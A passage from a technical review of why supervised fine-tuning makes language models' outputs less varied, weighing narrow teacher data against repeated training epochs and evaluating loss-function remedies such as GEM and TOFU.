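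Training to predict human text can therefore leave a model's output more or less varied than human writing, as the decomposition allows. Some of GPT-2's extra variety arose because the forum's writers shared context that the model lacked. They could read each other's stories, and one prompt asked them all to use the same fictional world.

Recent assistants usually produce less varied text than people. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares models with writers on the same Reddit forum and finds that the human stories resemble each other less. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama model's stories differed from each other in meaning 42% as much, on average, as human stories did. Expressed as a ratio of average similarities, like the CodeNet figure, this would be only about 1.24.

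*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares repeated answers from one model with answers from about three people per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 for models and 0.657 for people, and Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models' numerical ratings of short fictional cases also varied less than people's.

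These assistants had gone through several kinds of training on data the researchers didn't control. The comparisons show that finished assistants are often less varied than people, but not how much of the difference comes from SFT, let alone from repeated epochs.

Good human baselines are also becoming harder to collect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that people often give identical answers to prompts such as "as busy as a", so identical answers from models mean little without a human comparison. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

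## Narrow training answers as a rival explanation

An assistant's outputs may be uniform because its training answers were. Zhou and colleagues deliberately wrote some of LIMA's answers in a single tone, and a teacher model may produce much the same story each time it is asked for one. A student model that copies such a teacher perfectly will have far less variety than its base model, however few epochs it is trained for.

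*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes the strongest case for this explanation. It compares models that went through the same training stages on different data, and concludes that the make-up of the data determines where variety disappears.

### Three lineages of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from every stage after pretraining, so outsiders can measure output variety at each one. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, covering the base model and three lineages descended from it.

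Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples with no reasoning traces and with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

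The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, and removed any reasoning before comparing the answers. The tasks cover summaries, programs, mathematics and factual questions, instruction following, stories, and conversations that touch on people's values. The main measure, SBERT diversity, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs. The score is 0 when all 16 answers have the same meaning. The researchers also counted distinct word sequences, measured how often answers contradict each other, and estimated an effective number of different answers.

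### Where each lineage loses variety

The table gives the change in SBERT diversity as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety happened at SFT, whereas the Instruct models still had some variety after SFT and lost much of it at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Mind the Gap* (2025), which tracks story-writing models through their training stages, also found the steepest drop at DPO. RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety but were far less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

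Instruct's 38% loss of variety is measured against the base model. Its SFT began from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%, so this second round of SFT made the model more varied, both overall and on 13 of the 15 tasks. If further SFT always reduced variety, another 2.2 million examples should have reduced it again. This is the study's best evidence that the content of the training answers matters. The Think result also shows that a large loss of variety doesn't require a small dataset, since 2.3 million traces is over 2,000 times as many examples as LIMA had.

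Part of the fall in variety came from better answers. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both final models. But GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, picked the final models' stories about 97% of the time. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to about 0.80 on the same prompts. Loops in the base model's long texts could explain some of that rise, because a repeated sentence adds no new word sequences.

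The researchers also compared correct answers only. The loss of variety that remained ranged from under 10% of the original loss on HumanEval to 83% on IFEval, and was 57% to 64% in mathematics. The rest of the original loss came from having fewer wrong answers.

### Tasks on which broader data made little difference

Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more variety at SFT than Instruct on every task. Their breakdown by task shows two exceptions, IFEval and the conversation test WildBench. Averaging their figures by type of task gives a less even picture than the overall numbers:

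| Tasks | Lost by Think after SFT | Lost by Instruct after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (3) | 68% | 27% |
| Programming (3) | 68% | 48% |
| Mathematics and factual questions (4) | 60% | 17% |
| Instructions, stories and conversation (5) | 57% | 55% |

In the last group, which is closest to what people ask a general assistant, the broader data made almost no difference. Narrow answers could still be the cause there if the GPT models also write similar stories. The researchers describe Think's two teachers, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, as closely related, but those two come from different companies, while the three GPT models all come from one. The number of teachers is a poor measure of how much their answers vary.

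For summaries, the format of the answers may explain most of the difference in variety. The researchers report that variety did not recover when they made the Think models skip their reasoning. Yet in their results, the SFT checkpoint's average variety score on the three summary tasks rose from 0.114 to 0.248, close to Instruct's 0.258. Some of that variety probably comes from poor writing. On one set of news articles, the judge preferred the Think checkpoint's summaries to the reference in 97% of cases with reasoning and 56% without. It preferred Instruct's in only 20%.

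The strongest evidence for the data explanation comes from mathematics. After SFT, Instruct's correct answers to algebra problems were almost as varied as the base model's (0.110 vs. 0.119), while Think's scored 0.051. Because only correct answers were compared, a difference in mistakes doesn't account for the gap. The format doesn't either, since skipping the reasoning raised Think's score only to 0.058.

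### Copying a target with low entropy

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of variety to the SFT objective, which trains the model to match its training answers. Two related teachers write those answers, which cover only a limited part of what a model could say. The target therefore has low entropy, and a model that fits it well produces similarly narrow answers.

Adding teachers can raise the entropy of the target only so far. If m teachers each answer an equal share of the prompts at random, then

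entropy of the mixture ≤ average entropy of the teachers + ln m

Suppose two teachers each choose evenly among four story plots, which gives each an entropy of 1.386 nats. If they have no plots in common, their combined stories cover eight plots and the entropy rises to 2.079 nats. If they use the same four, it stays at 1.386. A base model that chooses evenly among 40 plots has an entropy of 3.689 nats, so even a model that perfectly copied the eight-plot mixture would have 44% less entropy than the base model.

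A student model that copied its teachers perfectly would be exactly as varied as they are. Karouzos and colleagues did not sample from the teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or vary the number of epochs. The 62% drop in variety is consistent with a student that matches its teachers and with one that is much narrower than they are. The study therefore can't separate the effect of narrow training answers from that of repetition.

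In theory, an imperfect student can be either more or less varied than its teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that, after SFT, a model's entropy matches the loss it was trained to minimise. This follows if multiplying all the model's scores by a constant can no longer lower that loss. On fresh teacher answers, the loss is H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. A student that can't quite imitate its teacher should therefore be slightly more varied, with entropy higher than the teacher's by the KL divergence.

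With a fixed set of answers, the same rule leads to the opposite result, because repeated epochs drive the loss on those answers towards zero and the model's entropy falls with it. A narrow teacher alone would thus leave a well-fitted student with at least as much variety as the teacher. Something else, such as repetition, is needed for the student to have less.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) examines students that train on one sampled answer per prompt. Imagine many such students, each with its own sample of the teacher's answers. The paper's argument has two steps:

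average entropy of the students ≤ entropy of the average student ≤ entropy of the teacher

The first inequality holds because averaging different distributions can only add spread. For example, models that have each memorised a different season are together as varied as people. The second inequality is an assumption, and it fails if all the students spread their probability too widely. The researchers tested it by drawing several answers from the teacher and the students at a range of teacher temperatures, measuring the variance of the answers' meaning vectors instead of entropy. It held in nearly all cases. However, the theorem allows equality, so it sets no minimum loss of variety, and it does not involve the number of epochs.

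*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different loss function preserves more output variety. If so, the training answers can't be the only influence on variety.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could vary the diversity of the teacher's answers independently of whether those answers repeat during training. One open model would answer, say, 1,000 prompts, at a temperature of 1 for varied answers and 0.5 for narrow ones. At each temperature, one student would train for 15 epochs on a single recorded answer per prompt. Another would train on the same prompts just as often, but with a newly sampled answer each time. The two students would differ only in whether their training answers repeat.

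After 1, 4 and 15 epochs, the researcher would sample perhaps 50 answers to each new prompt from the teacher and from each student. The researcher would sample the teacher at the temperature used to generate the training data and the students at temperature 1, since a student that accurately reproduces the teacher's output has already learned the sharper distribution. Each condition would need several runs because the order of the examples alone can change which answers a model gives most often.

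Suppose that the base model has 20 effective answers to a typical prompt, the varied teacher 10 and the narrow teacher 2. The last two columns give the number for the student under each explanation, with invented values for the effect of repetition:

| Teacher | Answers in each epoch | Student only copies its teacher | Repetition also narrows the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | New | 10 | 10 |
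| Varied | Same | 10 | 4 |
| Narrow | New | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow | Same | 2 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, variety falls by 90% from the base model under one explanation and by 93.5% under the other. These would be very hard to distinguish by comparing only the student and the base model. The collision ratio could distinguish them, because it would be 1 in one case and about 1.5 in the other.

If a student's output were less varied than its teacher's even with new answers in every epoch, repetition could not be the reason. A possible explanation would then be the neglect of rare patterns that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose.

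Another group of students could train repeatedly on the same text, but with the teacher's full next-token probabilities as the target. This would keep the repetition without pushing the students to give each recorded token all the probability. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difference would be large. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities memorised significantly less than models fine-tuned in the usual way. The teacher and an ordinary fine-tuned model had both memorised 696 examples that the student had not, and the student's predictions on those examples still had high entropy.

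### Studies that come close

Sha and colleagues varied both factors in their board games, where they knew the demonstrator's entropy. Their models lost more variety when trained on the data with one optimal move per position. But the other dataset recorded several answers to the same prompt, so the demonstrator's variety and the number of recorded answers changed together. Recording one randomly chosen optimal move per position would keep the demonstrator varied with only one recorded answer per prompt.

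Sheikh's experiment fills three of the four rows in the table, leaving out repeated training on the sharper solutions. The copy trained repeatedly on its solutions and the copy trained once on sharper solutions ended up a similar distance from the base model. But the first had become a poorer match for its demonstrator, while the second may have matched its sharper demonstrator almost exactly. Sheikh also measured single tokens rather than several whole solutions per prompt.

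Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, changed the number of teachers and kept the epochs at three. As students, they used Llama 3.1 assistants with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers to 13,500 prompts. Either one Llama model wrote all the answers, or four models from different developers each wrote a quarter. The researchers then scored how much the wording of each student's answers varied across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. With four teachers, the larger student scored 1.2 to 4.5 points higher than with one, depending on the size of the teachers, but the smaller student scored 0.8 points lower. Differences in the variety of meaning were not significant. Because these scores measure variety across prompts, they can't show whether a student gave fewer different answers to any one prompt than its teachers would.

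The same study confirms that teacher models write with less variety than people. A million tokens of the human answers would contain about 64,000 different tokens, according to the study's fitted curves, while a million tokens from the largest Llama model would contain about 43,000.

When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers, the student started out identical to the teacher, except that the teacher's answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The student's perplexity on human answers still rose from 8.3 to 11.0. The sharper samples, the three epochs of training, or both could have made it overconfident. The larger model's perplexity hardly changed when it trained on its own answers. Sampling several answers per prompt before and after training would have shown whether either student had become less varied than its teacher.

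Student models can also depart from their training answers without becoming narrower. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), 27% of the human comments used for SFT contained questions, compared with 41.5% of the trained model's comments. The model's comments were therefore more varied on this one feature. Two chosen at random would match on whether they included a question 51% of the time, compared with 61% for two human comments.

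## Changes to training that try to keep variety

Researchers have tried many ways of fine-tuning a model without narrowing its output. Each remedy targets a suspected cause, so its success or failure is evidence about that cause. If models lose variety because they memorise answers, they should keep more of it when training leaves them less than fully confident or supplies new answers, and remedies should help most when the data repeats many times. Most of the studies compare their remedy with ordinary SFT and not with the demonstrators, so they can show that a model's output became more varied but not whether it is as varied as it should be.

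### The tokens on which loss rises

Repetition raises the loss more on some tokens than on others. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for up to 180 epochs on a small collection of mathematical text. This was continued pretraining, in which a model keeps predicting whole texts, rather than instruction tuning. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply.

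The researchers sorted the validation tokens by the probability the base model had assigned them. The loss on the more predictable half dropped quickly and stayed near zero. On the least predictable quarter, it fell at first and then rose markedly.

Overconfidence would produce this pattern. More confidence in one token lowers the loss where nearly all writers would use that token, but too much raises it where they would choose among several, as with the card suits. The rise in average loss can therefore come from a minority of positions, those where writers would vary. But a model that was simply getting worse at mathematics might also do worst on these tokens, since a base model can be unsure because a step is difficult rather than because several continuations are acceptable. Accuracy fell in this experiment, so some of the rise probably reflects real mistakes.

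Wang and colleagues propose hiding some of the predictable tokens in the model's input, replacing each with an average of the whole vocabulary, and hiding more of them as training goes on. The context then varies between epochs, which should slow memorisation. The table shows the results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with losses presumably in nats.

| Highest share of predictable tokens hidden | Average accuracy | Epoch with lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss |
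|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 25 | 0.704 |
| 5% | 44.9% | 50 | 0.692 |
| 10% | 44.9% | 50 | 0.689 |
| 20% | 43.8% | 100 | 0.680 |
| 40% | 42.7% | after 125 | 0.670 |

Hiding tokens delayed overfitting, as expected if identical contexts are part of the cause. But the model with the lowest validation loss was also the least accurate, so validation loss is again a poor guide to accuracy, this time because it favours too much regularisation. The gain in accuracy was small even at the best settings. The researchers did not measure how varied the models' answers were.

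### Raising the sampling temperature

If training has only made a model overconfident, a higher sampling temperature might repair the damage without any change to training. For the model that gives "autumn" 97% and each of the other seasons 1%, a temperature of 3 changes these probabilities to 60.5% and 13.2%. The entropy rises from 0.168 to 1.105 nats, about 80% of the entropy of people's answers.

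The same setting also flattens the probabilities where the model should stay certain. Suppose the model has written the first half of "autumn" and gives the second half a probability of 99.9%, with the other 0.1% spread evenly over 1,000 wrong tokens. At a temperature of 3, the right token's probability falls to 9%. Even at 1.5, the model would misspell the word about one time in eleven. A single temperature therefore can't suit both kinds of token that Wang and colleagues distinguished.

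Nor can it bring back an answer that has fallen in the ranking, as the temperature-matched test of hyperfitted models illustrated.

### Rewarding entropy during training

Another simple idea is to add a reward for entropy to the SFT loss. For a context with recorded token y, the loss becomes

loss = −log p(y) − c · H(p)

where c sets the size of the reward. Li and colleagues, whose *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* introduces an alternative loss called GEM, trained a model with this reward for comparison. It put stray word fragments into an otherwise ordinary answer about Atlantis.

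They explain that the reward overwhelms the rest of the loss for very unlikely tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko object that its gradient shrinks to zero for such tokens when one computes it in the way that training programs do. Both points can be true. The combined push on the score of any other token j is

p(j) · [c · (−log p(j) − H) − 1]

This is tiny when p(j) is tiny, but positive once p(j) is small enough. Li and colleagues got their best results with c at 0.1. At that value, and with an entropy of about 0.4 nats, training raises every token whose probability is below about 0.003%. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and most of them are nonsense in any given context. If each token had a probability of 0.0001%, their combined probability would be 13%.

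GEM takes a different route. In theory it minimises

KL(p ‖ q) − c · H(p)

where q is the demonstrators' distribution. Nobody can compute this directly, since q is known only through the recorded answers, so Li and colleagues use a loss that has the same solution:

GEM loss = −log p(y) + Σ s(j) log p(j)

In GEM, s is the model's own distribution p, sharpened at a temperature β below 1, and each update treats s as fixed. If y is the recorded answer, the push on the score of option j is proportional to 1{j = y} − s(j), whereas the ordinary loss uses 1{j = y} − p(j). Suppose the model gives tea, coffee and water 60%, 30% and 10%, and the recorded answer is "coffee". The ordinary loss pushes tea down by 0.60 and water by 0.10. With β at 0.7, GEM pushes tea down by 0.69 and water by only 0.05. Most of the probability that coffee gains therefore comes from tea, the model's favourite, and GEM never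 directly raises a token that the data doesn't contain.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's updates are identical to those of a temperature-scaled loss, −β log s(y), where s is a sharpened copy of the model's output distribution. In effect, GEM fits this sharpened copy to the data, and the user then samples from the unsharpened model.

With unlimited fresh answers, GEM would therefore make the model more varied than the demonstrators, because the sharpened copy, not the model itself, would match them. For the drinks, the model would give 53%, 32% and 15%, with an entropy of 0.99 nats compared with the demonstrators' 0.90.

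GEM also doesn't remove the incentive to memorise. If the only recorded answer is "autumn", the loss is still lowest when "autumn" has all the probability. GEM only leaves the model further from that point. When the sharpened copy gives "autumn" 97%, the model itself gives it 89% and has an entropy of 0.46 nats, nearly three times that of the ordinary memorising model but a third of that of people's answers. Training for fifteen epochs on a thousand answers would therefore test GEM harder than Li and colleagues did.

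### What GEM changed in practice

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 answers from the UltraFeedback collection, written by GPT-4 and other models. They compared GEM with ordinary SFT and two common ways to reduce overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the model's weights a little at each update, and NEFTune adds random noise to the input. They measured entropy (presumably in nats) on 1,000 held-out answers and pass@100 on HumanEval.

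| Training | Entropy | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.42 | 75.5% |
| With weight decay | 0.41 | 76.6% |
| With NEFTune | 0.43 | 75.6% |
| GEM | 0.76 | 82.5% |

GEM nearly doubled the entropy and solved more problems within 100 attempts, while its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as ordinary SFT's (32.6% vs. 32.7%). It also caused less forgetting, with the average score on six general tests falling 0.3 points from the base model's, compared with 1.5 points for ordinary SFT.

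Weight decay failed, but it may have been too weak to test the idea that growing weights make a model overconfident. The run had only about 1,400 updates at a learning rate of at most 0.00002. If the program applied weight decay as AdamW does, the setting of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by less than 0.3% in total.

In chat, GEM performed about as well as ordinary SFT with one answer per question, and better when a reward model picked the best of 32. The picked answers had a win rate against GPT-4 of 50.4% for GEM and 47.3% for ordinary SFT. A reward model, apparently the same one, also decided the winners, so this shows that GEM's answers included some with higher scores, not that people would prefer them. The programming tests don't have this weakness.

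Li and colleagues sampled all the models at a temperature of 0.6. Since GEM amounts to training at a temperature of 0.7, the natural comparison is the ordinary model sampled at 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If that model also solved 82% of the problems, raising the sampling temperature would have worked as well as the new loss.

It is also unclear whether ordinary SFT had removed much variety in the first place. The researchers drew 32 answers to each of 100 questions and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. The base model, with five examples in its prompt, scored 14.2. Three epochs of ordinary SFT on a large dataset lowered the score only slightly, to 13.9, while the model trained with GEM scored 15.4.

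None of these figures measures how varied the teachers' answers are. *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs*, an earlier workshop paper on GEM, offers an indirect comparison: it reports lower perplexity with GEM than with ordinary SFT. If this was perplexity on held-out teacher answers, GEM's probabilities were closer to the teachers' than SFT's were, because the teachers' entropy adds the same amount to both losses. Some of the added variety would then match what the teachers write.

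### The tempered focal loss

Klypa and Cherednichenko treat the two causes they propose, neglect of rare patterns and forgetting, as separate problems that need separate remedies. They rely on GEM against forgetting. Against neglect they use the focal loss, which comes from computer vision:

focal loss = −(1 − p(y))^γ · log p(y)

The first factor is close to 1 for tokens the model predicts badly and close to 0 for those it predicts well, so training concentrates on the former. Their own loss, which they call TOFU, puts the two together:

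TOFU loss = −g · β · log s(y), where g = (1 − p(y))^γ − γ · p(y) · (1 − p(y))^(γ−1) · log p(y)

Each update treats g as a fixed weight. With γ at 3, the paper's value, g is 1.29 when the model gives the recorded token a probability of 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. A token at 90% therefore has less than half a percent of its usual influence, so the loss also strongly limits memorisation. AdamW can partly undo this by enlarging small updates, but it can't restore the balance between well-predicted and badly predicted tokens. TOFU acts on neglect, forgetting and memorisation at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them matters.

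Klypa and Cherednichenko tested fine-tuning without repetition. They trained six models for a single epoch on Alpaca or UltraFeedback, using a form of LoRA, then drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Alpaca. Self-BLEU here compares answers to the same prompt, so a lower score means more variety. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5. The last column is the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench, a separate set of prompts that invite different responses.

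| Loss | Self-BLEU | Quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss | 28.3 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

A single pass over the data made the answers far more alike, so repeated epochs can't explain the loss of variety. Narrow training answers could, since a language model wrote the ones in Alpaca. The altered loss functions recovered much of the variety with a small drop in quality, and ordinary SFT, GEM and TOFU ranked in the same order on these prompts for the other five models. It is untested whether the altered loss functions would also preserve variety over fifteen epochs.

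Two jokes, one about atoms and one about a chicken at a séance, made up seven of the ordinary model's ten attempts. The TOFU model told many more different jokes, but several of the punchlines made no sense, including one in which the chicken was trying to get to the "ouff-side". Answers from a model trained with λ-PR, another altered loss, were very varied, with a Self-BLEU of 2.8, but their quality score was 2.1, well below the base model's.

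Flatter probabilities also caused trouble in long mathematical solutions, where one wrong token can spoil the result. At a temperature of 1, the results for GEM and TOFU varied so much between runs that the researchers sampled both at 0.3, while keeping the ordinary SFT model at 1. TOFU then had the highest pass@16 in all nine combinations of model and test, but sometimes with much lower average accuracy. On GSM8K, one model's pass@16 rose from 81.7% to 88.0% while its average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. GEM's pass@16 on GSM8K was lower than that of ordinary SFT for all three models, perhaps because of the lower temperature. Because the temperatures differed, one can't tell how much of any difference comes from the loss function.

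More varied output could also include more harmful answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU creates no new weaknesses, and its effects on two models with built-in safeguards were small and mixed. GEM did worse on one of the two tests, where the share of malicious requests answered rose from 54.4% to 61.9% for one model and from 49.3% to 56.7% for the other.

### Stopping early and limiting confidence

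A developer who wants to avoid memorisation can train for fewer epochs, as many already do. *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists the recipes of several open-weight models, most of which used two to four epochs, far fewer than LIMA's fifteen. Choosing when to stop is difficult because validation loss can reach its lowest point long before the model gives its best answers.

Koh and colleagues add that no single stopping point suits a mixed dataset. They trained models on ten sets of questions together and tracked accuracy on each. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on one set of mathematics problems and after 2.75 on a set of science questions. Their method trains on the whole mixture until some set has passed its peak, returns to the checkpoint at that peak, removes the set and continues with the rest. Average accuracy over six models rose from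 61.9% to 63.7%. They used greedy decoding, so the gain does not measure variety. But the difference in peaks suggests that a model can have memorised one part of an instruction set while it is still learning from another.

Limits on confidence apply the same idea to individual tokens or answers. An early form of GEM stops training on a token as soon as it is the model's top choice. If the four seasons start at 25% each and the recorded answer is "autumn", training would stop with "autumn" barely ahead. Greedy decoding would then give "autumn", while sampling would still give all four seasons. Li and colleagues presented this as a prototype and used the softer version in their experiments.

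In Chen and colleagues' checkpoint curves, pass@N fell as confidence grew, which suggests limiting confidence according to the number of attempts. One can replace the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, with −log [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ], the negative log of the probability that at least one of N attempts is right. With N at 16, the gradient is 93% of its usual size for a right answer with a probability of 1%, but only 0.02% for one with a probability of 50%. This loss lowers accuracy for anyone who samples just once.

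### Averaging with earlier weights

Dang and colleagues, whose checkpoints showed a similar decline, had more success with averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint than with raising the temperature. A linear model might show why, because averaging its weights also averages its scores. If the early checkpoint gives each card suit 25% and the late one gives hearts 97%, the averaged model gives hearts 77%. Sampling the late checkpoint at a temperature of 2 would give the same result.

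Averaging checkpoints and raising the temperature have different effects on tokens that should stay certain. If both checkpoints assign the second half of a word a probability of 99.9%, so does their average, whereas a temperature of 2 would cut it to about 50% in the earlier example with 1,000 wrong tokens. Averaging therefore restores uncertainty mainly where fine-tuning removed it. It can also change the order of the options, which temperature can't. This is only a likely explanation, because a language model is not linear. The variety that averaging restores is also that of an earlier checkpoint, which may differ from that of the demonstrators.

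### More answers to each prompt

All these methods leave the training data unchanged, with one answer per prompt. Recording more answers per prompt removes the incentive to put all the probability on one of them. This remedy has the best evidence when judged by the right standard, which is how closely the model matches the source of its training answers. Skobelev and colleagues compared models trained on many people's answers with people, and Sheikh compared a model trained on changing solutions to the same problems with the model that wrote the solutions. Both found a close match. Sheikh's comparison is also the clearest test of memorisation, because it changed how often the solution texts repeated but not how often the problems did.

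This approach is hard because it needs many answers per prompt. If a prompt has ten equally likely answers, the formula for recorded frequencies gives an expected collision ratio of 10 with one recorded answer, 1.9 with ten and 1.1 with ninety. A set of LIMA's size would need 90,000 answers to have ninety per prompt. People can't supply a new answer for every epoch, but a teacher model can, given enough computing time.

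Some datasets contain more answers per prompt than researchers use. UltraFeedback has several models' answers to each prompt, but Klypa and Cherednichenko kept only the highest-rated one. Training on all the good answers would require no new data collection, and comparing them would give at least a rough measure of how varied the teacher models were.
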